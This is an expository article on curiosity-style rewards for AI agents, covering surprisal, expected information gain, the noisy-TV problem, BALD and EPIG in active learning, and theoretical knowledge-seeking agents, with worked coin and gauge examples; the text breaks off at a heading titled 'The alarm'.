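# Information-seeking objectives in AI agents and the pull toward what they predict worst

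## The basic ideas of prediction error, uncertainty and information gain

An information-seeking objective rewards an artificial agent for finding things out, either in place of a set task or alongside one. Statisticians have used such objectives since the 1950s to choose experiments. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, adopted them in the early 1990s to get agents to explore. In both fields, an observation can be hard to predict because its source has not yet been studied or because the source is random. If the reward does not distinguish between these cases, the agent keeps returning to noise.

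*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset, about freshwater fish or mortgages for instance, and chooses which hypotheses to test without being given a research question. A large language model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it against the data and reads the result, and it may repeat this 500 times. The system earns a reward only when a test moves the model's belief in the hypothesis across 0.5. To estimate that belief, the system asks the model several times before the test whether the hypothesis is true and counts the answers, then asks again with the result in the prompt. If the model answers yes 3 times out of 10 before the test and 9 times out of 10 afterwards, the system's updating rule moves the estimated belief from 0.33 to 0.59, so the test earns a reward. In a study with human experts, about two-thirds of the findings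 that had surprised the model also surprised the experts, which is decent evidence that the surprises did not come only from gaps in the model's knowledge.

The designers could instead have rewarded the system for results it predicted badly. That is a different objective, though it sounds similar. Explaining the difference requires a few definitions.

### Beliefs, forecasts and errors

A predictive model gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next. Most models have settings whose true values the agent does not know, such as the bias of a coin or the chance that a valve sticks. Call the settings θ, the agent's action a, and the resulting observation y. The model supplies p(y | θ, a), the probability of seeing y after action a if the settings are θ. The agent's prior, p(θ), spreads probability over the possible settings before it looks. After it looks, Bayes' rule turns the prior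 into a posterior:

p(θ | y, a) ∝ p(θ) · p(y | θ, a)

The agent gives more weight to settings of θ that assigned a high probability to what happened, and less to the others. Its forecast, p(y | a), is the average of p(y | θ, a), weighted by its current beliefs about θ.

When the forecast is a single number, the obvious score is the prediction error, the gap between what the model predicted and what the agent then observed. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) uses very simple learners of this kind. Each holds an estimate w, receives a number c, computes the error c − w, and moves w a fraction of the way towards c.

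When the forecast is a set of probabilities, the usual score is surprisal, −log₂ p(y). An outcome to which the agent gave a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an outcome at 1/8 has 3 bits. If the agent was certain, the surprisal is zero. Entropy is the surprisal that the agent expects before it looks:

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while the toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) derive entropy as the loss a forecaster expects from its own best forecast when loss is measured by surprisal. Using squared error instead gives the variance. They also stress that these quantities describe the agent's beliefs, which may match the world badly. An agent with a poor model can therefore have low entropy and still make wrong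 predictions.

None of this yet measures learning. For that, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, turn from uncertainty about y to uncertainty about θ. The information gain from an observation is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. The agent has to act before it sees y, so it averages over the outcomes it thinks possible, and the result is the expected information gain:

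EIG(a) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | y, a)]

This is the mutual information between θ and y, and mutual information is symmetric. Learning y reduces uncertainty about θ by as much, on average, as learning θ would reduce uncertainty about y. So the same number also comes from

EIG(a) = H[p(y | a)] − E_θ H[p(y | θ, a)]

which is often easier to think with: take the entropy of the forecast, and subtract the entropy that would remain, on average, if somebody told the agent the true settings. Houlsby and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, read this as a search for disagreement. The gain is large where the settings that the agent still finds plausible each make a confident forecast and the forecasts contradict one another.

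*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a new material. The agent keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each one predicts for the experiments it could run, and runs the most informative one. If every hypothesis predicts that the material melts at 400 degrees, heating it to 400 degrees won't help the agent choose between them. Neither will an experiment for which every hypothesis predicts the same wide scatter of results, even though the agent can't tell what the result will be.

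### Two coins

Suppose an agent may toss one of two coins. It knows that one is fair. It knows nothing about the other, so it starts with a uniform prior between 0 and 1 over that coin's probability of heads, θ.

The forecasts for the two coins are identical, because the fair coin has a one-half chance of heads and the average of θ over the uniform prior is also one half. Either toss therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, and whichever face comes up will have a surprisal of 1 bit. An agent that looks only at its forecasts has no reason to prefer one coin over the other.

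Now subtract what would remain if the agent knew the settings. It already knows them for the fair coin, so 1 bit remains and the expected information gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For the unknown coin, somebody who knew θ would face an entropy of

h(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂ (1 − θ)

which is 1 bit at θ = 1/2 and falls to zero at either end. Averaged over the uniform prior, that comes to

∫₀¹ h(θ) dθ = −2 ∫₀¹ θ log₂ θ dθ = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits

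and the expected information gain is 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.28 bits.

Measuring the change in the agent's beliefs gives the same answer. After one head, the agent's density over θ changes from uniform to 2θ, which favours high values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is 0.28 bits. A tail shifts the beliefs equally far towards low values. Agarwal and colleagues compute this divergence for their language model's beliefs and call it Bayesian surprise. Their updating rule also starts from the same uniform prior.

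The gain also shrinks with use. If the first toss lands heads, a second toss has an expected gain of about 0.20 bits.

### What more data can remove

The unknown coin's 1 bit splits into 0.28 bits that come from not knowing the bias and 0.72 bits of chance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard terms, calling the reducible part epistemic uncertainty and the irreducible part aleatoric uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also explains the difference with a coin. Someone who has flipped it a thousand times knows its bias far better than someone who has just picked it up, but each flip is still just as random.

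Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the split in general for an agent with exactly Bayesian beliefs:

expected surprisal = expected information gain + irreducible entropy

The last term does not shrink as the agent learns, so an agent rewarded for surprisal can keep collecting reward by watching a screen of static. This is the noisy-TV problem. In a deterministic world the last term is zero, so rewards for surprisal and information gain are equal in expectation. This fits the observation by Elmoznino and colleagues that surprisal works very well in deterministic environments and fails in random ones.

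The 0.28 bits is an average over all the coins the agent might have. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that expected information gain only estimates how far predictive uncertainty will eventually fall, and can be badly off. If the coin is fair, the agent will be as unsure of the next toss after a million tosses as it was at the start. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the agent's uncertainty about the next toss will eventually fall by more than half a bit.

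Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to some way of collecting data. In Young's example, an agent has to predict a hidden bit. It could see the bit at place B, but all its data come from place A, where it sees only fair coin flips unrelated to anything else. The agent is 1 bit uncertain, and the standard measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would have none left. Yet no amount of data from place A reduces it, while a single look at place B removes it. An agent that can choose where to look may be able to reduce such uncertainty by switching sources, but for one that draws all its data from a single source, collecting more may be useless even where nothing is random.

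### Adding an intrinsic reward to the task reward

A designer normally supplies a reinforcement learning agent's rewards: points in a game, or a signal when a robot finishes a job. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, contrast this extrinsic reward with intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. Their human parallel is the student who does mathematics homework out of interest, next to the classmate who does it for the grade. The usual practice is to add the two:

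r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

The weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. At β = 0 the agent pursues only the task reward. If β is positive and there is no task reward, the agent's only goal is to explore.

Adding r_intrinsic to r_task helps most when task rewards are rare. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) mentions a maze that rewards the agent only at the exit, and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before it gets any reward. Until the first success, the agent has no task reward to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Suppose a maze has twenty forks, and at each fork one branch leads on and the other ends the attempt. An agent choosing at random gets out about once in a million attempts. An intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar corridors lets the agent learn before it ever finds the exit, and draws it deeper into the maze. But while r_task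 stays at zero, r_intrinsic alone determines where the agent goes, so there is no task reward to correct a badly chosen r_intrinsic.

### Surprise, expected learning and improvement

An agent can receive an intrinsic reward for being surprised, for expecting to learn, or for having improved, and people often call all three curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues trace the idea from early designs that rewarded surprising observations, to a refinement that rewarded the fall in prediction error, to later versions based on expected information gain. They want to reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that act to improve a model of their environment, and they criticize current language-model agents for mostly just varying how they sample from a fixed model. Even so, they accept prediction error, information gain or learning progress as the measure. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement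 Learning* (Achiam and Sastry, 2017) derives surprisal and learning progress as two approximations to a single definition of surprise.

The loose usage does little harm until noise comes in. Surprisal scores an observation y with the model as it stood before the observation: −log₂ p_old(y). Expected information gain comes from the agent's beliefs before it looks. Learning progress, in its classic form, updates the model on y and scores y again, so the reward is log₂ p_new(y) − log₂ p_old(y). Here are the three for the two coins and a die that the agent knows is fair, all in bits:

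| Next observation | Surprisal | Expected information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll of the fair die | 2.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss of the fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown coin, never tossed | 1 | 0.279 | 0.415 |
| Unknown coin, after 5 heads and 5 tails | 1 | 0.058 | 0.107 |
| Unknown coin, after 50 heads and 50 tails | 1 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

A surprisal reward makes the agent keep rolling the die. A reward for expected information gain makes it flip the coin whose bias it doesn't know, and that reward falls toward zero as the agent learns the bias. *Intrinsically motivated exploration*, a set of exercise solutions from the Swiss university EPFL, derives the same pattern for an agent that keeps counts of outcomes. If the agent has tried an action T times, the next observation changes its estimates by 2 × (prediction error) / (T + a constant). In a random world the prediction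 error settles above zero, but the change in the estimates still goes to zero because T keeps growing.

Learning progress ranks the coins in the same order as information gain, but the two are different quantities. Information gain is a forecast, based on beliefs, of what an observation would teach an ideal reasoner, while learning progress measures how much the actual learner improved. A Bayesian agent with the right hypotheses would expect to learn a lot from a display that runs through a long fixed code, whereas a small neural network might watch it for hours without improving, so its learning progress would be zero. Such a network may lose nothing by ignoring the display, since it cannot learn the code.

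The measurement can also go wrong. The zeros in the table's last column assume a learner that has stopped adjusting to the die and the fair coin. Suppose instead that one of the simple learners of Linke and colleagues estimates the probability of heads and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result. If the estimate is 0.5, a head moves it to 0.55, which predicts that head 0.14 bits better than the old estimate did. Something similar happens after every toss, forever, because a step towards an outcome always makes that outcome look more predictable. Linke and colleagues found that rewards for the amount of learning can produce sensible behaviour if each learner lowers its own learning rate when it can make no progress. Elmoznino and colleagues describe scoring the updated model on later observations instead of the one it has just absorbed, which also avoids the problem because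 moving the estimate towards heads doesn't help predict the next toss of a fair coin.

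## Which measurement an information-gain rule chooses

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that scientists could rate an experiment by how much they expect to learn from it. He took the entropy that Claude Shannon had defined for communication and applied it to beliefs about an unknown quantity, which gives the expected information gain defined above. For a factory that tests light bulbs to decide whether to ship them, a test that couldn't change the decision is worthless. Lindley, however, had in mind a scientist whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

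The measure later also gained a decision-theoretic justification, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, credits to José Bernardo in 1979. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents it in terms of forecasts. An experimenter states probabilities for the unknown quantity and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true value. An experiment's expected information gain is the amount by which it should raise that score on average. Under this scoring, a bit about one unknown counts as much as a bit about any other, which becomes a problem when only some of the unknowns matter.

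### The Gaussian case

Suppose an agent wants to know a fixed quantity f, such as the depth of water in a well, and can take readings y of it. The agent's beliefs about f follow a bell curve with variance s², and each reading adds random noise with variance n². More readings will reduce s² but not n². The forecast for y is then a bell curve with variance s² + n². Since a bell curve with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe v) bits, the entropy of the forecast is

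H[p(y)] = ½ log₂(2πe(s² + n²))

If somebody told the agent the true depth, only the noise would remain:

H[p(y | f)] = ½ log₂(2πe n²)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected information gain:

EIG = ½ log₂(1 + s²/n²)

A reading gives half a bit of information when s² and n² are equal, and more as the agent's uncertainty grows relative to the noise. For any given s², a gauge with less noise gives more information than one with more, so the ranking of the two gauges doesn't depend on the prior. Lindley used the measure to compare some pairs of experiments in this way.

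If every option has the same noise, the gain and the total predictive variance both rise with s² and rank the options identically. The best measurement is then exactly the one that the model predicts worst. An agent can skip the subtraction and go wherever its forecast has the highest entropy, a strategy that statisticians call maximum entropy sampling. With unequal noise the shortcut fails. Here are three gauges in three unrelated wells:

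| Gauge | Reducible variance s² | Noise n² | Total predictive variance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.07 bits |
| New | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.16 bits |
| Noisy | 1 | 100 | 101 | 0.007 bits |

An agent that seeks surprise reads the noisy gauge, because it expects the largest errors there. It will keep reading that gauge, because the total variance can never fall below 100. An agent that seeks information reads the new gauge instead, because one reading of it provides as many bits as 400 readings of the noisy gauge.

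The formula also gives the order of later readings. After k readings of a gauge, the next one has an expected gain of

½ log₂(1 + 1/(k + n²/s²))

so the ratio n²/s² acts like a number of readings that the agent has already taken. That number is 10 for the familiar gauge, 0.25 for the new one and 100 for the noisy one, and the rule always goes to the gauge with the lowest total. It reads the new gauge ten times, then starts to share its readings between the new gauge and the familiar one, and turns to the noisy gauge only after about 190 readings. So even a correct information rule gets round to the noisy gauge eventually. Bits measure proportional improvement, and halving a variance of 1 counts for as much as halving a variance of 0.01.

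### When the model has the noise wrong

All of this relies on the agent knowing n². Suppose its model wrongly assumes that the noisy gauge has a noise variance of 1, like the others. Readings from that gauge scatter with a variance of about 101, and the model has to explain the scatter somehow. If it reads everything above 1 as ignorance about the depth, it sets s² to 100. The apparent gain from a first look is then

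½ log₂(1 + 100/1) ≈ 3.3 bits

which is nearly three times the gain from the new gauge. The information rule now makes the same choice as the surprise rule.

But with a simple Gaussian model, the mistake wears off. If s² and n² are fixed in advance, the variance that remains after k readings is

1 / (1/s² + k/n²)

and the readings themselves appear nowhere in this expression. The first reading might miss the forecast by ten units, and the model would still cut its variance from 100 to 0.99. The apparent gain from a second look is about 0.5 bits, so the rule moves on to the new gauge. It then alternates between the two, and the noisy gauge takes ten of the first twenty readings when it should have had none. That is wasteful, though it isn't capture. The model also becomes far too confident. After ten readings it puts its remaining variance at 0.1, while the average of ten such readings really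 has a variance of 10.

The attraction lasts only if something keeps restoring the variance that each reading removes. This can happen if the model refits s² to its recent errors while leaving n² at 1. The errors at the noisy gauge stay large, so after every reading the refitted s² returns to about 100 and the expected gain from the next reading returns to 3.3 bits. A model that assumes the water level drifts between readings also regains uncertainty. An endless supply of noisy gauges can have the same effect if the agent treats each one as a new unknown, because learning to ignore one gauge does not lead it to ignore the next.

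In all these cases, the error about the noise also has to persist. A model that can refit n² can correct the error if it assumes the depth is fixed. Repeated readings of a fixed depth can differ only because of noise, so ten readings are enough to show that n² is far from 1. Once the model estimates the noise correctly, the apparent gain drops sharply.

laplax, a software library that adds uncertainty estimates to neural networks, comes with a demonstration of refitting. A small network learns a wavy curve from eleven starting points and sixteen more that an information-gain rule picks. After each new point, the code retunes the overall scale of the model's uncertainty to match its errors. Most of the chosen points lie between 0 and 1, where the curve varies most. The documentation explains that the errors there were larger, which raised the estimated variance, which drew the rule back. In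 this case the noise was equal everywhere and the errors came from a stretch of curve that was hard to fit, so going there was reasonable. (It didn't help much: in the one run shown, the final error was 0.39, against 0.41 for a network trained on random points.) A step that converts errors into reducible variance would treat errors from noise in the same way.

### What the information is about

In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992), the physicist David MacKay asked what a learner should seek information about when it picks its own training data. He gave three answers, and each leads to a different criterion.

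Total information gain is the information a measurement provides about the model's parameters. For a model with Gaussian noise, it is given by the formula above, where s² is now the variance of the model's prediction at an input x. If the noise is constant, the learner should therefore sample where its error bars are widest.

Marginal information gain measures how much a measurement is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's output at one chosen input u. For a measurement at x, the gain is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the reading at x and the output at u. The gain is zero when they are uncorrelated and grows as the correlation strengthens. When several inputs matter, the learner averages this gain over them.

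The remaining criterion, model comparison, measures information about which of two rival models is right. Measurements are most valuable where the models clearly predict different results. If the models start out equally likely, no amount of data can yield more than 1 bit of this information.

Whether a rule seeks information about the parameters or about a particular output makes a big difference even for a straight line. Take f(x) = a + bx, with prior variances of 1 for both a and b, noise variance of 1, and inputs from −3 to 3. The variance of the prediction at x is 1 + x², which is 1 in the middle and 10 at either end. A reading in the middle gives 0.5 bits of information about a and b, and a reading at either end gives 1.73. After a reading at 3, a rule that maximizes this gain chooses −3, where a reading still gives 1.19 bits.

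If the learner instead wants to know the output at x = 0, a reading at 0 is worth 0.5 bits and a reading at either end only 0.07. The laplax demonstration shows the same effect with its network. When the programmers asked about the curve at 1.0, 3.5 and 3.7, the rule sampled mostly near the last two. In another run, they asked about the curve at 3.0 but wanted no readings between 2.5 and 3.5, so they told the model that readings there were almost pure noise. The rule took none there, although the real noise was no higher than elsewhere. The rule relies on the noise level given to the model, so it favors places where that level is understated and avoids places where it is overstated, regardless of the instrument's actual noise.

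Sampling at the edges is good practice if the true relationship is a straight line, because two distant points fix a slope better than two close ones. However much data the learner has, the variance of a straight-line model's prediction is always greatest at one of the ends. If the true curve has a hump in the middle, the rule will therefore keep alternating between −3 and 3. The uncertainty in the fitted line will shrink, but the rule will never select the measurement that would reveal the hump.

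MacKay warned that all three criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, meaning that at least one model under consideration, with some setting of its parameters, matches the real process. He wrote that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness". Simulation studies have since tested rules of this kind on models that are wrong in various ways.

Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, split a learner's expected squared error into three parts, which shows where the straight-line learner goes wrong. Noise is the scatter in the data, which no learner can remove. Variance is the part that comes from having this particular training set. Bias is the part that would remain on average over all possible training sets of that kind, such as the gap between a straight line and a hump. Their rule picks the measurement that should most reduce the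 learner's variance, averaged over the inputs it will have to make predictions for. This reduces the pull towards the edges, since rare inputs carry little weight in the average. The rule also doesn't target noise. But it assumes that bias is negligible, so it doesn't help a learner whose main problem is bias.

There is a theorem for the case where the assumption holds. Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, compares an experimenter who always chooses the most informative input with one who draws inputs at random from a fixed distribution. Under his conditions, the first experimenter's beliefs converge on the truth, and in the long run they are never more spread out than the second's and usually less so. (The measure of spread is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which for a single unknown is just the variance.)

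An information-gain rule can require far fewer measurements than random choice. Suppose a researcher wants to find the faintest tone a listener can hear, and the listener hears every tone above the threshold and none below it. Each well-chosen tone halves the range where the threshold might lie, so ten tones are enough to find it among a thousand levels. With random tones, most answers become predictable once the range is narrow. The advantage is smaller if the listener's answers near the threshold are uncertain.

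Paninski's theorem has a few technical conditions about smoothness. It also requires that for every wrong model, some input would distinguish it from the true one, and that the prior give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true model. The straight-line learner violates the prior condition because no straight line is close to a hump, so the theorem does not apply to it, however well it maximizes information.

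### Disagreement in classification

A model that sorts images into cats and dogs gives each image a probability of being a cat. A label is close to random for a badly smudged photograph and almost certain for a sharp one, so the noise varies from input to input and maximum entropy sampling is unsafe. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* notes that the method had behaved badly in toy classification problems, returning again and again to points near the boundary between classes or in regions of high noise. Its alternative is Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, which scores an input x by

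BALD(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_θ H[p(y | x, θ)]

This is the formula given earlier for the expected information gain about the parameters θ, so BALD and MacKay's total information gain are the same quantity.

Suppose two settings of θ are equally plausible. Under both, the chance that a smudged photograph shows a cat is 0.5. For a photograph of an unfamiliar breed, the chance is 0.95 under one setting and 0.15 under the other. The predictive entropy is 1 bit for the smudged photograph and 0.99 bits for the breed, so maximum entropy sampling selects the smudged photograph. BALD selects the breed, because it scores the smudged photograph at 0 bits and the breed at 0.54. An older method, query by committee, has several versions of the model vote on each input's label and selects the input with the most even split. It can also choose badly, because it counts votes without considering the probabilities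 behind them. Two models that put the chance of a cat at 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote evenly, though they hardly disagree.

The form of the equation also greatly reduces the computation required. To calculate the drop in the entropy of θ directly, a program has to compute a new posterior for every candidate input and every label it might receive. With 1,000 images and 10 possible labels, that means 10,000 updates. BALD needs only the current posterior and the entropies of predicted labels, which are easy to calculate.

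### Information about the predictions that matter

BALD removes the attraction to noise that the model recognizes as noise, but not the pull towards the edges. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) criticize it for this in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. Most people who train a classifier want good predictions and have no interest in the parameters themselves. BALD values all information about the parameters equally and doesn't account for which inputs the model will receive in use.

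The proof uses a flexible model whose predictions at distant inputs are almost independent of one another. The goal is to predict a function between 0 and 1, but the learner takes M readings at the inputs M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information these readings give about the parameters goes to infinity, while the information they give about the function between 0 and 1 goes to zero. With M = 10, the ten readings run from 10 to 100. If each has a reducible variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, each is worth half a bit. BALD therefore counts about 5 bits in total, though almost none of that information is about the function between 0 and 1.

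The same thing happens with finite data. In a simulation with two-dimensional inputs, the learner started with four labelled points and chose more, up to 50, from a pool of unlabelled ones. As the pool grew from 100 points to 100,000, BALD's accuracy fell, and with the largest pool it did far worse than choosing at random. All the pools came from the same distribution, but a larger pool contains more points far from all the others, and BALD chooses those. Bickford Smith and colleagues also cite Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), who found that BALD did not beat random choice at answering questions about images until a substantial part of the pool had been removed.

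Their replacement is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. The designer specifies a distribution p* of the inputs on which the model will have to make predictions. EPIG draws a target input x* from it and asks how much the label y at the candidate x would reduce the entropy of the unknown label y* at the target:

EPIG(x) = E_{x*, y} ( H[p(y* | x*)] − H[p(y* | x*, x, y)] )

EPIG averages over targets x* and over the labels y that are possible under the model. MacKay's average over chosen inputs is a close precursor, but it uses a fixed list of inputs and a Gaussian approximation. In classification, EPIG requires more computation than BALD because it compares each candidate with many targets.

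Bickford Smith and colleagues tested EPIG on telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, where it matched or beat BALD with both types of model they tried. It also beat BALD in three experiments with handwritten digits. Its lead was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits, so most of the labels were of little use. EPIG kept most of its advantage even when the learner had no information about p* and drew its targets from the pool, which makes the method more practical than it first appears. However, these are all classification problems of modest size, and the tests come from EPIG's inventors.

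EPIG can help even when the model's noise figure is wrong. In the three-well example, if the agent only needs to predict readings of the familiar and new gauges, the noisy gauge has an EPIG of zero, even for the model that assumes a noise of 1. The wells are unrelated, so the water level in one reveals nothing about the others.

If the agent has to predict all three gauges equally often, EPIG no longer protects it from the noisy gauge. For the model with the wrong noise, a reading of the noisy gauge appears to provide 2.8 bits about that gauge's next reading, when the true figure is below 0.0001. A reading of the new gauge offers only 0.74 bits about its own next reading. EPIG can steer an agent away from noise that is irrelevant to its task, but for noise within the task it depends on n² as much as BALD does.

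## Proofs about agents that seek only knowledge

A rule like BALD picks measurements from a fixed set, but an agent moving through a world changes what it can observe later, for instance by going through a door that locks behind it. To find out how a reward for information makes such an agent behave, theorists study an idealized version called the knowledge-seeking agent. It has unlimited computing power and a prior over entire environments, and its only goal is to gain information about the one it is in.

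The computer scientist Laurent Orseau described an agent that seeks only knowledge in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent that maximizes reward. AIXI needs a teacher to decide what counts as success, and Orseau wanted an agent that didn't. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces the basic idea to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995.

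### Seeking entropy and seeking information

The agent starts with a list of possible environments and gives each one a weight w(ν). The weights add up to 1. Once the agent has a policy for choosing its actions, an environment ν assigns a probability ν(e) to every sequence of observations e up to some final step. The agent's own forecast is the weighted average:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define two values that a policy can have:

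V_H = E_ξ[ −log₂ ξ(e) ]

V_I = Σ w(ν) · E_ν[ log₂ ν(e) − log₂ ξ(e) ]

The entropy-seeking agent, which goes back to Orseau (2011), picks the policy with the highest V_H, the total surprisal it expects from everything it will see. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced an information-seeking agent, which maximizes V_I. Each term of V_I measures how much better someone who knew the environment would predict than the agent does, and the terms sum to the expected information gain about the environment.

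As with a single coin toss, expected surprisal is the sum of expected information gain and irreducible entropy, now added up over the agent's whole life:

V_H = V_I + Σ w(ν) · H(ν)

where H(ν) is the entropy that the sequence would still have for somebody who knew ν. If every environment on the list is deterministic, the last term is zero and both agents rank all policies identically. If some are random, H(ν) grows with every step that the agent spends watching noise.

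Suppose a room contains twenty closed drawers, each holding a red or a black card, and a screen that shows 8 bits of static per step. Opening a drawer takes one step and yields 1 bit. Over a thousand steps, the entropy-seeking agent only watches the screen and collects 8,000 bits, because opening a drawer yields 7 fewer bits than watching the screen for a step. The information-seeking agent opens all the drawers and collects 20 bits. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau acknowledged that his earlier agent works only in deterministic environments and might watch a detuned television forever.

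The entropy-seeking agent can fail even without noise if its forecast gives some probability to the world ending. Leike and Hutter give an example with two environments and two buttons. Button A has a 0.1 probability of showing a digit, which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Button B has a 0.5 probability of showing 0, whichever environment the agent is in. If the pressed button shows no digit, the world ends. If the agent applies the entropy formula to these probabilities as they stand, A scores 0.43 and B scores 0.5, so it presses B, even though it can't learn anything from doing so. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this, because A then scores 1 bit and B scores zero.

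### A limit on the total gain

The information-seeking agent can collect only so much reward in its lifetime. Its gain up to any step is the entropy of its prior minus the entropy of its beliefs at that step. A single observation can leave the agent less certain than before, but on average observations never do. Since entropy over a list of environments cannot be negative,

V_I = H(w) − E[ H(w | e) ] ≤ H(w)

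for every policy and every horizon. The expected gains of the individual steps are never negative and add up to at most H(w), so no more than H(w)/ε steps can have an expected gain of ε or more. With sixteen equally likely environments, H(w) is 4 bits, and at most 400 steps can be worth a hundredth of a bit each. V_H has no such limit, since static pays the same on every step.

A screen whose statistics the agent doesn't know may be worth watching for a while. But the reward from it has to run out, and any other action that still offers a worthwhile gain will then look better. If the agent has nothing left to learn anywhere, every action is worth zero, and watching the screen is as good as any other.

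There is a second proof that applies to each environment separately. The forecast ξ(e) is a sum that includes w(ν) · ν(e), so it is at least that large, and therefore

log₂ ν(e) − log₂ ξ(e) ≤ log₂ (1/w(ν))

Averaging over environments gives H(w) again. The inequality also limits the agent's surprisal in the true environment. If the agent gave that environment a prior probability of 1/1,000, its total surprisal will never be more than 10 bits above that of somebody who knew the truth.

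A prior over an infinite list of environments can have infinite entropy, H(w). Solomonoff's prior, the usual choice in this field, does. It gives an environment the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Because an infinite H(w) doesn't limit how much information the agent can expect to gain, theorists give the agent a finite horizon or make it discount later gains. The limit for each environment still holds and equals K bits.

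Both limits can fail in practice if the true environment is missing from the list. Suppose the agent believes that a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, when the coin is actually fair. When the agent considers the two equally likely, it expects to gain 0.12 bits from the next toss. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 70% by 7/3 and each tail multiplies them by 3/7, so the odds return to even whenever the counts of heads and tails are equal. This happens about 80 times on average in 10,000 tosses, and it keeps happening however long the tossing continues. H(w), which is 1 bit here, still limits the gain the agent expects at the start, but that expectation comes from a wrong model.

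### What the agents learn, and what they can compute

A Bayesian agent that pursues reward learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. If it always takes the left door, it may stay wrong about the right one. Orseau and colleagues prove that their information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, even when the environment is random. They also prove that it does not count noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. Avoiding traps makes sense given its goal, because an agent stuck where there is nothing to learn can gain no more information. Their toy experiments and a later gridworld demonstration with a noisy tile agree with the theory. These results are about learning and don't establish whether such an agent would be safe.

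No ordinary program can run these agents exactly, because Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate them in a weak sense. It keeps revising its choice of action and eventually settles on one that is close to optimal, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Their construction needs an oracle for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, to find exactly optimal actions. They expected that this could not be improved but did not prove it.

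Information seeking can also be one part of an agent's behavior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp seeks information whenever it could gain more than a threshold amount, and pursues reward otherwise. The threshold and the share of steps spent exploring both fall over time. Leike and Hutter give a version that a program can approximate, and prove that its average shortfall from the best possible reward goes to zero in every computable environment, provided the agent's effective planning horizon grows slowly enough.

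### Whether one history can stand in for another

The guarantee about untaken actions covers only what the agent could still do from where it is, not opportunities it has already lost. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, include those lost opportunities. They take two policies that start from the same point and ask whether the history collected under one can reproduce what the other would have seen.

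The reproduction is done by a decoder, a procedure that may flip coins but isn't told which world it is in. It receives the history collected under policy A and outputs an imitation of a history under policy B. In each world, the error is the total variation distance between the imitations and the real thing, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. What counts is the error of the best decoder in its worst world:

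δ(A, B) = min over decoders of ( max over worlds of the error )

A is at least as good as B if, for each finite length of B's history, a long enough history from A brings this error as close to zero as desired. If B is not also at least as good as A, then A strictly dominates B. The comparison needs no prior. When someone uses the history to make a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, replacing B's history with an imitation from A lowers the expected payoff by at most δ.

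### The alarm

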